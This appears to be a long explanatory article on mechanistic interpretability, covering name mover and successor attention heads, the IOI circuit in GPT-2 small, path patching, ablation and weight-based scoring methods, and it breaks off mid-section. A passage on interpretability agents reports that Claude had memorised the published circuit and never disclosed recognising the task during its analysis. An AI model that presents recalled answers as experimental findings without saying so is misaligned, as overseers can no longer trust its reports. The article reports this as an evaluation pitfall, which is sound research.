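# Name mover heads and successor heads: how language models route names and increment numbers

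## What is an attention head, and what does it mean to say that it has a job?

Name mover heads and successor heads are two kinds of attention head. Attention heads carry information from one place in a text to another within a transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. A language model predicts what comes next in a text. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, predicts "Mary". Given "If this is January, the next is", the larger open model Pythia-1.4B predicts "February". A name mover head contributes to the first prediction by copying a name from earlier in the text to the model's output. A successor head contributes to predictions like the second by turning an item in an ordered sequence into the next item.

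Models develop these heads during training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the predictions improve. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability then try to work out what computation the numbers perform. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described name mover heads while explaining how GPT-2 small handles the Mary and John sentence. The researchers, who worked at the AI safety group Redwood Research, named the task indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". A year later, *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) reported the second kind of head. Three of the four researchers on that paper were at the University of Cambridge. The fourth, Arthur Conmy, led the project and had also worked on the Redwood paper.

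### From text to logits

A model first splits its text into tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 entries in models of this kind. Common words are single tokens, often with the preceding space included, and rarer words are split into pieces. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" without one. For the IOI experiments, Wang and colleagues used only names, places and objects that are single tokens, so that each grammatical role fell at the same position in every sentence built on the same template.

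Each token then becomes a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and thousands in a large one. This starting vector encodes which token it is and, in GPT-2, its position in the text. It is the first state of the *residual stream*, the running vector at each token position. The stream does no computation itself, and Elhage and colleagues compare it to a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream, does a calculation, and adds the result back, where it stays for all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

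Each layer consists of an attention part, which has several heads that run in parallel, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, the feed-forward part), which transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in all. A head's label usually gives its layer and then its number within that layer, both counted from 0, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

Only the attention heads move information between positions. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers. It can predict the next token only from the current one, so it can learn only word pairings, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". At the end of the Mary and John sentence, the current token is "to", which contains no information about Mary. For the model to answer with her name, some head must move the name, or something derived from it, to the last position.

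The model makes its prediction there. It multiplies the final state of the residual stream by a matrix called the unembedding, which gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score called a *logit*. To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. The gap between two logits therefore determines the odds between the two tokens, regardless of the other 50,000 scores. A gap of 1 means odds of e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1.

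Researchers' main measure is this gap, the *logit difference*, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the main wrong answer, here "Mary" minus "John". Anything that raises both logits equally, such as evidence that some name must come next, cancels out. Over 100,000 IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and the model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of cases. A gap of 3.56 means that the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, because the model also gave probability to other continuations, which don't affect the logit difference.

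Because the residual stream is a sum, the final logits are very nearly a sum too, with one term for each head and each MLP. The terms are not exactly in units of logits because GPT-2 rescales the stream just before the unembedding, a step called layer normalisation. Even so, the additive structure makes it sensible to ask how much a single head contributed to the logit for "Mary".

### Where a head attends and what it writes

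At each position a head assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones. The weights add up to 1, and they are what "attention" means: a head *attends* strongly to a token if the weight on that token's position is large. The head then takes a weighted mix of the vectors at those positions, transforms it, and adds the result to the stream at its own position. Leaving out layer normalisation and constant terms, the output of a head at position *i* is

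$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j*, $A_{ij}$ is the attention from *i* to *j*, and $W_{OV}$ is a matrix that training has fixed. The attention weights come from a second matrix, $W_{QK}$. For each pair of positions the head computes the score $x_i^{T} W_{QK}\, x_j$, and it turns the scores into weights in the same way that the model turns logits into probabilities.

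The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it writes given what it attends to. Elhage and colleagues justify analyzing the two matrices separately with a thought experiment in which one runs the model once, records all the attention weights, and then runs it again with those weights frozen. In a model with only attention heads, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, and one can read off what each head does to each token it attends to.

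The separation also causes errors in the model's predictions, which shows that it is more than a convenience of notation. In a one-layer model, a single head that raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at", because what the head writes depends on the token it attends to ("keep") and not on the token it writes at ("in" or "at"). Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors.

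An invented example shows how the two parts combine. Suppose that at the last position of the Mary and John sentence, a head gives attention 0.6 to "Mary", 0.2 to "John" and 0.2 to other words, and that its OV matrix adds 10 times the attention on any name to that name's logit. The head then adds 6 to the logit for "Mary" and 2 to the logit for "John", so it contributes +4 to the logit difference. If nothing else in the model favoured either name, the odds on "Mary" would be e⁴ to 1, or about 55 to 1. If the two names' attention weights were swapped, the same OV matrix would make the odds 55 to 1 on "John". A copying head therefore gives the right answer only if its attention falls on the right name, and in GPT-2 small a chain of other heads directs its attention there.

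A successor head fits the same formula with a different OV matrix. A name mover's matrix turns "Mary" into a higher logit for "Mary", while a successor head's matrix turns "January" into a higher logit for "February". The two kinds of head are also defined differently. Wang and colleagues define name movers by both halves of the head, on one task in one model. These heads attend to names from the last position and copy them. Gould and colleagues define successor heads by what the weights would write if the head attended fully to a given token. They require the right successor for more than half of the tokens in a list of numbers, days, months, letters and similar sequences. This test is easy to repeat on any model, but it doesn't show when the head attends to such tokens in ordinary text, which they had to study separately.

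### Circuits and ablation

A single head rarely does much alone. A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components, and the connections between them, that researchers claim is responsible for a given behaviour. The components may be whole heads and MLPs or smaller units such as single neurons. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. They count each head only at the token positions where it matters, so the circuit contains 1.1% of all the head-position pairs in their sentences. Running a circuit on its own means running the whole model with everything outside the circuit switched off.

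The general term for switching off a head is *ablation*. Later layers still read from the stream when a head is ablated, so one has to specify what replaces the head's output. There are three common ways to do this.

| Form | What replaces the head's output | What the model loses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A vector of zeros | Everything the head wrote, both its average output and its variation from text to text |
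| Mean ablation | The head's average output over a reference set of texts | Only the variation around that average |
| Resample ablation | The head's output on another text | What was particular to this text, with another text's particulars put in its place |

In the invented example, all three kinds of ablation reduce the head's contribution to the logit difference from +4 to zero, but the head's remaining output differs. After zero ablation, the head adds nothing to any logit. Mean ablation over sentences with many different names makes it raise every name's logit slightly and equally. Resampling from a sentence about Alice and Tom makes it add 6 to the logit for "Alice", even though that name isn't in the original text.

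The choice matters most when later components use the head's output. A head may add nearly the same vector on every text, and later layers may depend on that constant. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives the example of a head that always adds 100 to the stream. Zero ablation of that head could wreck the model's performance, even though the head carries no information about the input. Mean ablation would change nothing. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in practice and used mean ablation instead.

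They averaged over sentences with the same grammatical form but three unrelated names, so that no name repeated. Averaging over IOI sentences would have preserved whatever those sentences have in common, including the fact that one name occurs twice, which the model needs to solve the task. An ablation result is always relative to a reference set, and a different set can give a different number.

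The drawback of mean ablation is that it may remove too little. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in models trained for reasoning, tried several variants, found that they often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, and went back to zero ablation. It therefore treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely. Resampling and the other forms of ablation share a further problem, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls "spoofing". The replacement can send later components a false signal, so part of the damage comes from that signal rather than from the loss of the head's output. The paper instead replaces the output with the constant that hurts the model least, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

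### Why an attention pattern is not enough

Attention weights are easy to display, but they can't establish a head's job on their own because they reflect only the QK half. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small that attend to names much as name movers do but *lower* the logit of the name they attend to. Someone who saw only that these heads attend from "to" back to "Mary" would have concluded that they help the model predict "Mary".

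A large attention weight can also move very little information. When no token matches, a head often attends to a default token, where the vector it would copy is close to zero. In later layers, the vector at the position of "John" represents more than "John", because earlier heads have added information from other positions. Attention weights therefore show which position a head reads from, but not what information it reads there.

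Finally, the output may not depend on the head at all. In 2019 Paul Michel, Omer Levy and Graham Neubig tested the 144 heads of BERT, an older language model, by removing heads and measuring the loss of accuracy. Most heads contributed very little, according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026). Saying that a head has a job means that the model's output would change in a particular way if the head wrote something else, and only an intervention can test that. Wang's group therefore started with path patching, an intervention that replaces a head's output along chosen routes only, and then used attention patterns to interpret the heads that mattered.

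*Induction heads*, the earlier finding on which both papers built, show that an attention pattern can be both informative and misleading. Elhage and colleagues discovered them at Anthropic in two-layer transformers without MLPs. An induction head continues repetitions by predicting [B] in a text of the form [A][B]…[A], whatever A and B are. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". It does so by attending to the token that followed [A] last time, and its attention weights show this clearly. But they don't show that it depends on a head in an earlier layer, which has marked each token with the identity of the token before it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) later found such heads in much larger models and defined them by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary statistics about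 which words go together don't help.

Induction heads also appear in the IOI circuit, where they help signal that "John" has occurred before but do not supply the next word. A head can therefore have different jobs in different settings, and causal evidence from a single task does not settle how specific a job is. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested this on six tasks, including IOI, in five models of two to four billion parameters. Ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs reduced accuracy on that task, but the drop was only 0.7 percentage points larger than when other tasks' circuits were ablated. With a second method of finding circuits, the difference was 5.4 points. Both methods were automated and the circuits contained a large share of MLPs, so the result does not carry over directly to a circuit of heads that researchers traced by hand. Even so, a label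 like "name mover" needs tests on other tasks before it can describe what a head does in general.

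## How do researchers find out what a head does?

Researchers can intervene on a model while it processes a prompt and measure how the prediction changes, or they can examine a head's weights, which are the same for every prompt. Wang and colleagues found the name movers by intervention and then checked the weights. Gould and colleagues first searched the weights of many models for heads that increment tokens, then studied when those heads matter in ordinary text.

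### Path patching

Researchers measure a head's *total effect* on the logit difference by ablating the head and letting the rest of the model run as usual. The total effect combines the head's *direct effect*, which is what it adds to the logits itself, with its *indirect effect*, which is what it changes through later heads that use its output.

In the invented example, the name mover contributes +4 to the logit difference when it attends mostly to "Mary" and −4 when its attention to the two names is swapped. Suppose an earlier head causes it to attend to "Mary", and without that head the attention would swap. The earlier head writes nothing that directly changes either name's logit, so its direct effect is zero. Its total effect is 8, all of it indirect. Ablation would show that both heads matter but not that they do different things. It can also understate a head's contribution, because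 other heads may compensate, as they did when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers.

Path patching separates these effects. It needs a *sender* (the head under study), a *receiver* (a later head's input, or the final state of the residual stream), an original prompt and a partner prompt that differs from it in some chosen respect. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the output of every head.
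2. Prepare a third run, on the original prompt. Give the sender its stored output from the partner prompt, and hold every other head to its stored output from the original prompt.
3. Carry out this run, letting the MLPs and layer normalisation recompute their outputs.
4. Work out what the receiver's value would now be, and store it.
5. Run the model on the original prompt once more, replace only the receiver's value with the stored one, and let everything after it compute normally. Compare the logit difference with that of the untouched model.

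Because step 2 freezes the other heads, the sender's changed output can reach the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLPs. A "direct" effect is therefore one that doesn't pass through another attention head, and it includes whatever the MLPs do with the sender's output. If the receiver is the final state of the residual stream, the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

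The partner prompt determines what the experiment removes. Wang and colleagues took their partner prompts from the ABC distribution, which uses the IOI templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Emma gave a drink to". The grammar stays the same, but no name occurs twice, so the prompt gives no reason to prefer one of the first two names.

Their mean ablations also use averages over ABC prompts, because an average over ordinary IOI prompts can hide what a head does. Suppose that at the second "John" a head writes 5 units of a signal that means "this name has occurred before". Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so the head's average over IOI prompts is also 5. Replacing its output with that average changes nothing, and the head looks useless. The average over ABC prompts is 0, so replacing the output with that average removes the signal.

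Using the ABC distribution for the replacement preserves any signal that both kinds of prompt share, such as that some name should come next, so the method misses heads that supply it. The logit difference doesn't measure that signal either. The method therefore finds the components that choose between the names, which are only part of what the model needs to answer "Mary".

### Searching backwards from the logits

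Wang and colleagues started at the output, using the final state of the residual stream at the last position as the receiver and patching each of GPT-2 small's heads in turn. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, so these heads normally raise it. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 increased it, so these two normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

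The next receivers were the three helpful heads themselves. A head takes in information at three points. It computes a *query* from the position it writes to and a *key* from each position it might attend to. The match between query and key sets the attention score, so the QK matrix combines the two. The head also computes a *value* from each position it might attend to, which is the information it moves if it attends there.

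The team reasoned that the name movers' values were just the names, and that the keys could contain little about the task because "Mary" comes so early in the sentence. So they patched into the queries and found four heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Patching into the values of those heads led them to four heads in earlier layers, and patching into the keys of two of these led them to two more.

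At each step backwards, researchers choose which input to follow, and a different choice can reveal different heads. When the team later patched into the keys of the S-inhibition heads, they found three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, whose attention patterns were harder to interpret. The team did not intervene on the MLPs when tracing the circuit.

Path patching shows that a route matters, but not what information travels along it. After each step, the researchers therefore examined the attention patterns of the heads they had found and ran a test suited to each suspected job. For the name movers, they took the dot product of the head's output with each name's unembedding vector, which measures how strongly the head writes towards that name's logit. They then checked whether this number rises with the head's attention to the name, as it should if the head copies what it attends to.

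### Passing tokens through a head's weights

That comparison covers only the names and sentences in the experiment. To check whether a head copies names in general, researchers can ignore its actual attention pattern and calculate what it would write if it put all its attention on a single token.

Wang and colleagues did this with a *copy score*. They took the state of the residual stream at a name's position just after the first layer's MLP, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, and converted the result to logits with the final layer normalisation and the unembedding. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the original name was among the five highest logits. For heads suspected of suppressing names, they reversed the sign of the OV matrix before multiplying. All three name movers scored above 95%, against less than 20% for an average head. The average head is a better baseline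 than chance, because five tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would include the name only once in 10,000 trials.

Gould and colleagues needed a similar test for incrementing, and they wanted one that requires no sentences at all. Elhage and colleagues had already described a head's effect on tokens with the product $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix that turns tokens into vectors and $W_U$ is the unembedding. Gould and colleagues insert the first layer's MLP, written MLP0, and call the result the *effective OV circuit*:

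$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

Read from right to left, the formula embeds a token, passes it through MLP0, applies the head's OV matrix and converts the result to logits. In the resulting matrix, each column corresponds to an input token and each row to an output token. Including MLP0 makes sense because it changes the embedding a great deal before later heads receive it. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that knocking out MLP0 reverses the sign of the logit difference on IOI, while knocking out any other single MLP has little effect.

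The *successor score* uses this circuit on eight sequences: the numbers 1 to 200, number words up to "twenty", ordinal words up to "tenth", days, months, abbreviated days, abbreviated months, and letters. For the input "Monday", the head passes if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day. Days and months wrap around, so the successor of "Sunday" is "Monday", but the other sequences end. The score is the share of tokens for which the head passes, and a head that scores above one half counts as a successor head.

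A head could meet the threshold by incrementing every number but no day, month or letter, because 200 of the 294 items in the eight sequences are numbers, not counting variants such as the same word with a space before it. A single score therefore can't show whether a head has a general ability to increment, so the separate results for each sequence matter too. The sequences also differ in difficulty, since "Tuesday" has to outscore only six other days, while "57" has to outscore 199 other numbers.

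### Scoring every head for many relations

An OV matrix might do many things besides copying and incrementing. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, turned tests of this kind into a general procedure called MAPS. For each head, they computed a matrix *M* with a row for every input token and a column for every output token. *M* is the effective OV circuit with rows and columns exchanged. For the largest model they studied, however, they left out MLP0 because the results were better without it.

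A relation is then a list of token pairs, such as "France" and "Paris" for country to capital. If $D_R$ is the list for relation *R*, and $m_s$ is the row for input token *s*, the head's score is

$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \mathbb{1}\left[\,t \in \mathrm{top}_k(m_s)\,\right]$$

Elhelo and Geva score a head on a relation by the share of token pairs whose second token has one of the *k* highest values in the first token's row of the head's matrix. To find heads that suppress a token, they reverse the sign of the row. They tested 20 relations, including name copying, adjective to comparative, and year to following year, and they count a head as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%.

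The tests differ in what counts as success, so a percentage from one is not comparable with a percentage from another.

| Measure | Input | What counts as success | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy score | A name's vector after the first layer | The name is among the top 5 logits in the whole vocabulary | None; the comparison is with an average head |
| Successor score | A single token, passed through MLP0 | The successor has the top logit within its own sequence | More than half of the tokens |
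| MAPS, name copying in GPT-2 and Pythia | A single name, passed through MLP0 | The name has the top score in the whole vocabulary | 15% of the names |
| MAPS, most other relations in GPT-2 and Pythia | A single token, passed through MLP0 | The related token is among the top 10 in the whole vocabulary | 15% of the pairs |

Random matrices rarely pass the 15% threshold. Elhelo and Geva replaced the heads of six models with random matrices of similar scale. In GPT-2 xl, MAPS assigned a relation to 5 of the 1,200 random matrices, compared with 250 of the real heads. In the other five models, it assigned a relation to none of the random matrices. Still, "implements" is a strong word for what the test requires. GPT-2's vocabulary contains 43 of the country and capital pairs, so a head passes if its top ten tokens include the capital for as few as seven countries.

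In GPT-2 small, MAPS classified all three published name movers as name copiers and both negative name movers as name suppressors. It also identified 21 other heads that copy names. Six of these were backup name movers that Wang and colleagues had already described, and it missed the other two of their eight backups. (The main text of the paper gives the number of previously unrecognised heads as 25, a figure that the appendix does not reconcile with its own count.)

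Elhelo and Geva add that each of the five published heads implements many other relations, but they don't list these for GPT-2 small. They do list them for GPT-2 medium, where an earlier study had found heads that copy names and colours to the output. Many of those heads also map a country to its capital or its language, and a year to the following year. By this loose standard, the same head can be a name copier and, when the input is a year, a kind of successor head.

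To check whether the scores predict behaviour, the researchers removed the heads with the highest scores for a relation and measured the model's accuracy on prompts that require it. In Pythia 12B, removing 56 heads reduced accuracy at predicting the next year from 92% to zero, while removing 56 random heads reduced it only to 87%. For name copying, removing 150 heads reduced accuracy from 100% to 24%, while removing random heads had no effect. However, only 22 heads in that model pass the 15% threshold for years and 23 for names, so the experiment removed many more heads than MAPS would label. It therefore supports the ranking of the heads but not the choice of threshold.

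A fixed list of relations will also miss any job that nobody thought to include. Elhelo and Geva therefore picked out the tokens that each head's OV matrix amplifies most, listed the outputs it most promotes for those tokens, and had the OpenAI language model GPT-4o describe any pattern. It described one for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. One head in Pythia 6.9B, 16.11, turns "week" into "month" and "month" into "year", a progression that no successor test would contain. In 80% of cases, human graders agreed with GPT-4o about whether a pattern existed. In most of the other cases, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the graders could not see.

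### Comparing heads' weights with one another

These scores don't show which heads work together. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, but each head reads from and writes to it through 64-dimensional subspaces. If an earlier head writes to much the same subspace that a later head reads to compute its queries, the earlier head is well placed to influence where the later one attends.

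Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measure this overlap with principal angles. The angle $\theta_1$ is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The angle $\theta_2$ is the smallest that remains among directions perpendicular to those already chosen, and so on up to $\theta_{64}$. The projection kernel adds up their squared cosines:

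$$\mathrm{PK}(S, S') = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_i$$

The score is 64 if the two subspaces coincide and 0 if they are entirely perpendicular. Two random subspaces of this size have an expected score of 64²/768, or about 5.3, so a score near that is not evidence of a connection.

An older measure, the Composition Score of Elhage and colleagues, multiplies the matrices of the two heads together and compares the size of the product with the sizes of the originals. A few directions with large weights can dominate that score. The projection kernel avoids this by ignoring the size of the weights, but it therefore counts a direction that a head hardly uses as much as the head's most important one.

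The new measure recovers some of the connections that path patching had found in the IOI circuit. Overlap is high between what the S-inhibition head 8.10 writes and what the name mover 9.6 reads for its queries. It is also high between the output of previous-token heads such as 4.11, which pass on information about the preceding token, and the keys of induction heads. But the measure misses the connections in the middle of the circuit, from the heads that detect the repeated name to the S-inhibition heads. That information passes mainly through values, and Yamagiwa and colleagues found none of these connections among the 20 strongest overlaps between outputs and values in GPT-2 small. Overlap with the S-inhibition heads' keys, a secondary route in the original study, was also small.

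They also tested whether highly ranked pairs tend to contain heads with a known role in IOI. On a standard measure of ranking quality (the area under the precision-recall curve), the projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the Composition Score 0.265. A quarter of the heads had a label, so a random ranking would get roughly 0.25. The improvement is real, but the test counts a pair as a success because of the heads in it, whether or not path patching found a connection between them. The projection kernel is more useful for suggesting which heads to examine. For example, it showed that head 4.7 overlaps with many other heads, and 4.7 turned out to attend mostly to its own position.

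### Where weights and interventions disagree

Researchers can't determine from weights alone what a head contributes to a prediction. Head 8.11 in GPT-2 small, for example, has a MAPS score of 0.88 for name copying but is not in the IOI circuit. When Elhelo and Geva ran the model on "This is a document about" followed by a name, the head's output favoured that name in 23% of cases, compared with 92% on a prompt that lists names next to copies of themselves. The head can copy names, but whether it does so depends on where it attends, and the OV matrix contains no information about that.

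A high copy score or successor score is evidence that a head can copy names or produce the next item in a sequence, but only an intervention can show that the model relies on that ability for a given prompt. Across the heads of GPT-2 xl, the MAPS score for name copying correlates at 0.97 with the heads' actual outputs when attention is confined to the name, but at 0.70 when attention is unrestricted.

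Each intervention result, by contrast, holds only for the prompts used. But intervention is the only one of these methods that could have identified what the S-inhibition heads do. Those heads mostly transmit the position where the repeated name first occurred, which a list of token pairs cannot describe. Elhelo and Geva acknowledge this limitation. They also find fewer recognisable relations in early layers, where heads may produce information for later heads rather than for the output.

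### Automated search and AI agents

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow. Patching 144 heads on 200 pairs of prompts takes 28,800 patched runs for the first receiver alone, and a researcher then has to choose the next receiver. In 2023 Arthur Conmy, one of the researchers on the IOI paper, and several colleagues automated the search with a method called ACDC. It works backwards through the connections between a model's components, replacing what flows along each one with its value on another prompt. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, it deletes the connection. Edge attribution patching is a faster approximation that estimates the effect of patching every connection from a handful of runs. It multiplies the change in each component's output between the two prompts by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the result is to that output along a given connection.

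Both methods return a list of components and connections, whose length depends on the threshold, but neither shows what the components do. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tried to automate that stage too. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic, the components of six published circuits, including IOI in GPT-2 small. The agent could display attention patterns, convert intermediate states to logits, and patch activations. For each component, it proposed several hypotheses, chose experiments to test them, and repeated this until it settled on a description, which took about 14 tool calls on average. GPT-5 then judged which of the published descriptions the agent's description matched.

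The agent's descriptions often agreed with the published ones, but a simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass, did about as well. Haklay and colleagues also found several reasons to distrust the agreement, one being that some published labels were doubtful. An earlier study had called head 2.6 in the small model Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but in 150 ordinary texts the head attended most to the preceding token only 42% of the time. An agent that disagreed with this label would have lost marks for a defensible answer.

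Claude had also already memorised much of the IOI circuit. When asked about it without any experiments, it listed the classes of heads with their layer and head numbers. It correctly named the three name movers and the four S-inhibition heads. It also listed five duplicate token heads, which detect a repeated token, but Wang and colleagues identified only three. The two extra heads were 1.4, which is not in the published circuit, and 2.2, which is in the circuit as a previous-token head. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit. Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions did not use the original paper's terms, so the problem would have been easy to miss.

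To find out how far Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled versions of the same results. Accuracy fell substantially once the shuffled part exceeded 70%, so Claude was not simply reciting. Accuracy barely changed below that level, but the experiment can't show whether this was because the real pattern was still visible through the noise or because memory filled the gaps.

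They also proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's predictions nearly unchanged. For each pair of heads, they swapped the QK and OV parts separately and used the change in predictions as the distance between the heads. In the IOI circuit, the heads closest to 10.0 were the other name movers. They then measured how well different groupings fit these distances, using a standard score that runs from −1 to 1. The published IOI classes scored 0.21, the agent's groups averaged 0.03, and random groups scored −0.28. On another task, about the colours of objects, the published classes scored only 0.02, so either those heads do not fall into clear groups or swapping weights does not capture what they have in common.

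## How does GPT-2 small pick the right name?

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small's attention heads find it roughly by listing the names, crossing out any that occur twice, and giving the one that remains. Heads in layers 0 to 6 detect that "John" has occurred before, and where. Heads in layers 7 and 8 carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads in layers 9 and 10 attend less to "John", so they attend to "Mary" and copy it.

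Five positions matter in this account. IO is the position of "Mary", the indirect object. S1 and S2 are the positions of the first and second "John", the subject. S1+1 is the position right after S1, here "went". END is the final "to", where the model makes its prediction.

| Heads | Act at | Attend to | What they write | What reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads: 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 | The token before this one was "John" | Keys of the induction heads |
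| Duplicate token heads: 0.1, 3.0 (weaker: 0.10) | S2 | S1 | "John" has occurred before, and where | Values of the S-inhibition heads (for 0.10, their keys) |
| Induction heads: 5.5, 6.9 (weaker: 5.8, 5.9) | S2 | S1+1 | "John" has occurred before, and where | Values of the S-inhibition heads (for 5.8 and 5.9, their keys) |
| S-inhibition heads: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | Which name and which place to avoid | Queries of the name movers |
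| Name movers: 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | "Mary" | The unembedding, which turns it into a logit |

The circuit also contains two kinds of heads that the path from "John" to "Mary" does not depend on. Backup name movers take over the copying when the main name movers are removed, and negative name movers make the right name less likely, even on ordinary prompts.

### Two routes to the repeated name

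At the second "John", the duplicate token heads attend directly to the earlier token that matches it. To check that they do this for tokens in general and not just names, Wang and colleagues ran the model on 100 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Each token in the second half then has a match 100 positions back, and the model can't use the meaning of the text to find it. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads that attended most to the matching token.

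Head 0.10 attends from the second "John" to the first, but also noticeably to the tokens in between, so Wang and colleagues call it a "fuzzy" duplicate token head. It did not stand out in the test on random tokens. In ordinary text it attends strongly to the current token, and also to an earlier occurrence when the current token is a repeated name. Yamagiwa and colleagues recomputed the scores and replaced 0.10 with 0.5, which scored highest.

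The other route goes through "went", the word after the first "John". There, heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend to the previous token and add information about "John" to the residual stream. In later layers, the induction heads at the second "John" match on that information and so attend to "went". On the random sequences, 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most strongly to the token after the earlier match. They were also among the 20 heads that most raised that token's logit, so they meet both parts of the usual definition of an induction head.

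An induction head normally helps to continue a repetition, so in the IOI task it would raise the probability of "went" after the second "John". This doesn't affect what the model predicts four words later. The head instead affects the answer because its output at S2 depends on where it attended. That output therefore contains information about where "John" first occurred, which the S-inhibition heads use. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the output encodes this information. For lack of time, they also left out some checks of the weights, such as whether the OV matrices of the duplicate token heads copy information about position.

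The weaker induction heads, 5.8 and 5.9, show the induction pattern less clearly. Head 5.8 attends to S1+1 more than to any other token except the first in the text, but with a weight below 0.1. Head 5.9 also attends to tokens before S1. Wang and colleagues suggest that these two heads and 0.10 amplify the information that the other heads supply.

The induction heads and duplicate token heads provide the same information by two routes, but the circuit performs much worse without either group. Run on its own, with the rest of the model ablated, the circuit has a logit difference of about 3.1. This drops to 0.97 without the four induction heads and to 0.60 without the three duplicate token heads. The two drops add up to more than 3.1, so the later heads seem to need both inputs at once. Removing the two previous token heads leaves a logit difference of 1.31, which suggests that the induction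 heads depend on them for most of their contribution.

### From the second "John" to the last word

By the end of layer 6, S2 holds the information about where "John" first occurred, but END does not. The S-inhibition heads move it there. On average they give 0.51 of their attention at END to S2. They don't attend directly to S1, so any information they write about S1's position must come from what earlier heads wrote to S2.

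By the end of layer 8, END holds both that information and the name "John", and no name mover has used either yet. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) uses S2 after layer 6 and END after layer 8 to test methods for finding such information inside the model. These are the points where the information is complete and still in one place.

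The name movers then compute their queries from the vector at END. On average, they place 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". Using prompts with three unrelated names, Wang and colleagues patched the path from all four S-inhibition heads to these queries, and attention shifted from "Mary" towards the first "John". The name movers therefore depend on the S-inhibition heads to choose between the names.

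They don't seem to depend on them to find names in the first place. *Beyond Components* (2025) examined head 9.6 with a *singular value decomposition*, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_k s_k\, u_k v_k^{T}$$

Each part responds to one direction $v_k$ in its input and writes along one direction $u_k$, with strength $s_k$. A QK matrix compares two vectors, so each of its parts instead pairs a direction in the query's vector with a direction in the key's. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 parts. One part of 9.6's QK matrix gives high attention scores to names and places and low scores to verbs and function words. Other parts detect the start of the text. The head's weights therefore favour names even before it receives any signal about "John".

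The more a name mover attends to a name, the more its output tends to favour that name. Over 500 samples, the attention on a name correlated at more than 0.81 with how far the head's output pointed towards that name's logit. The name movers' high copy scores show that they copy names in general. The correlation is a little rough because it ignores the final layer normalisation, but Wang and colleagues got similar results when they tried to account for it.

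GPT-2 small very reliably picks the right name in sentences of this type. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) used a smaller pool of 16 names and found that the right name had the higher logit in every prompt. The mean logit difference was 3.73, close to Wang's 3.56.

### Which name to avoid, and which place

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers' attention away from "John" with either of two signals. A *token signal* contains the name itself, so the name movers attend less to "John" wherever it occurs. A *position signal* indicates where the repeated name first appeared, so the name movers attend less to that position, whatever name is there. Both signals have the same effect in an ordinary prompt, so such prompts can't show which one the model is using.

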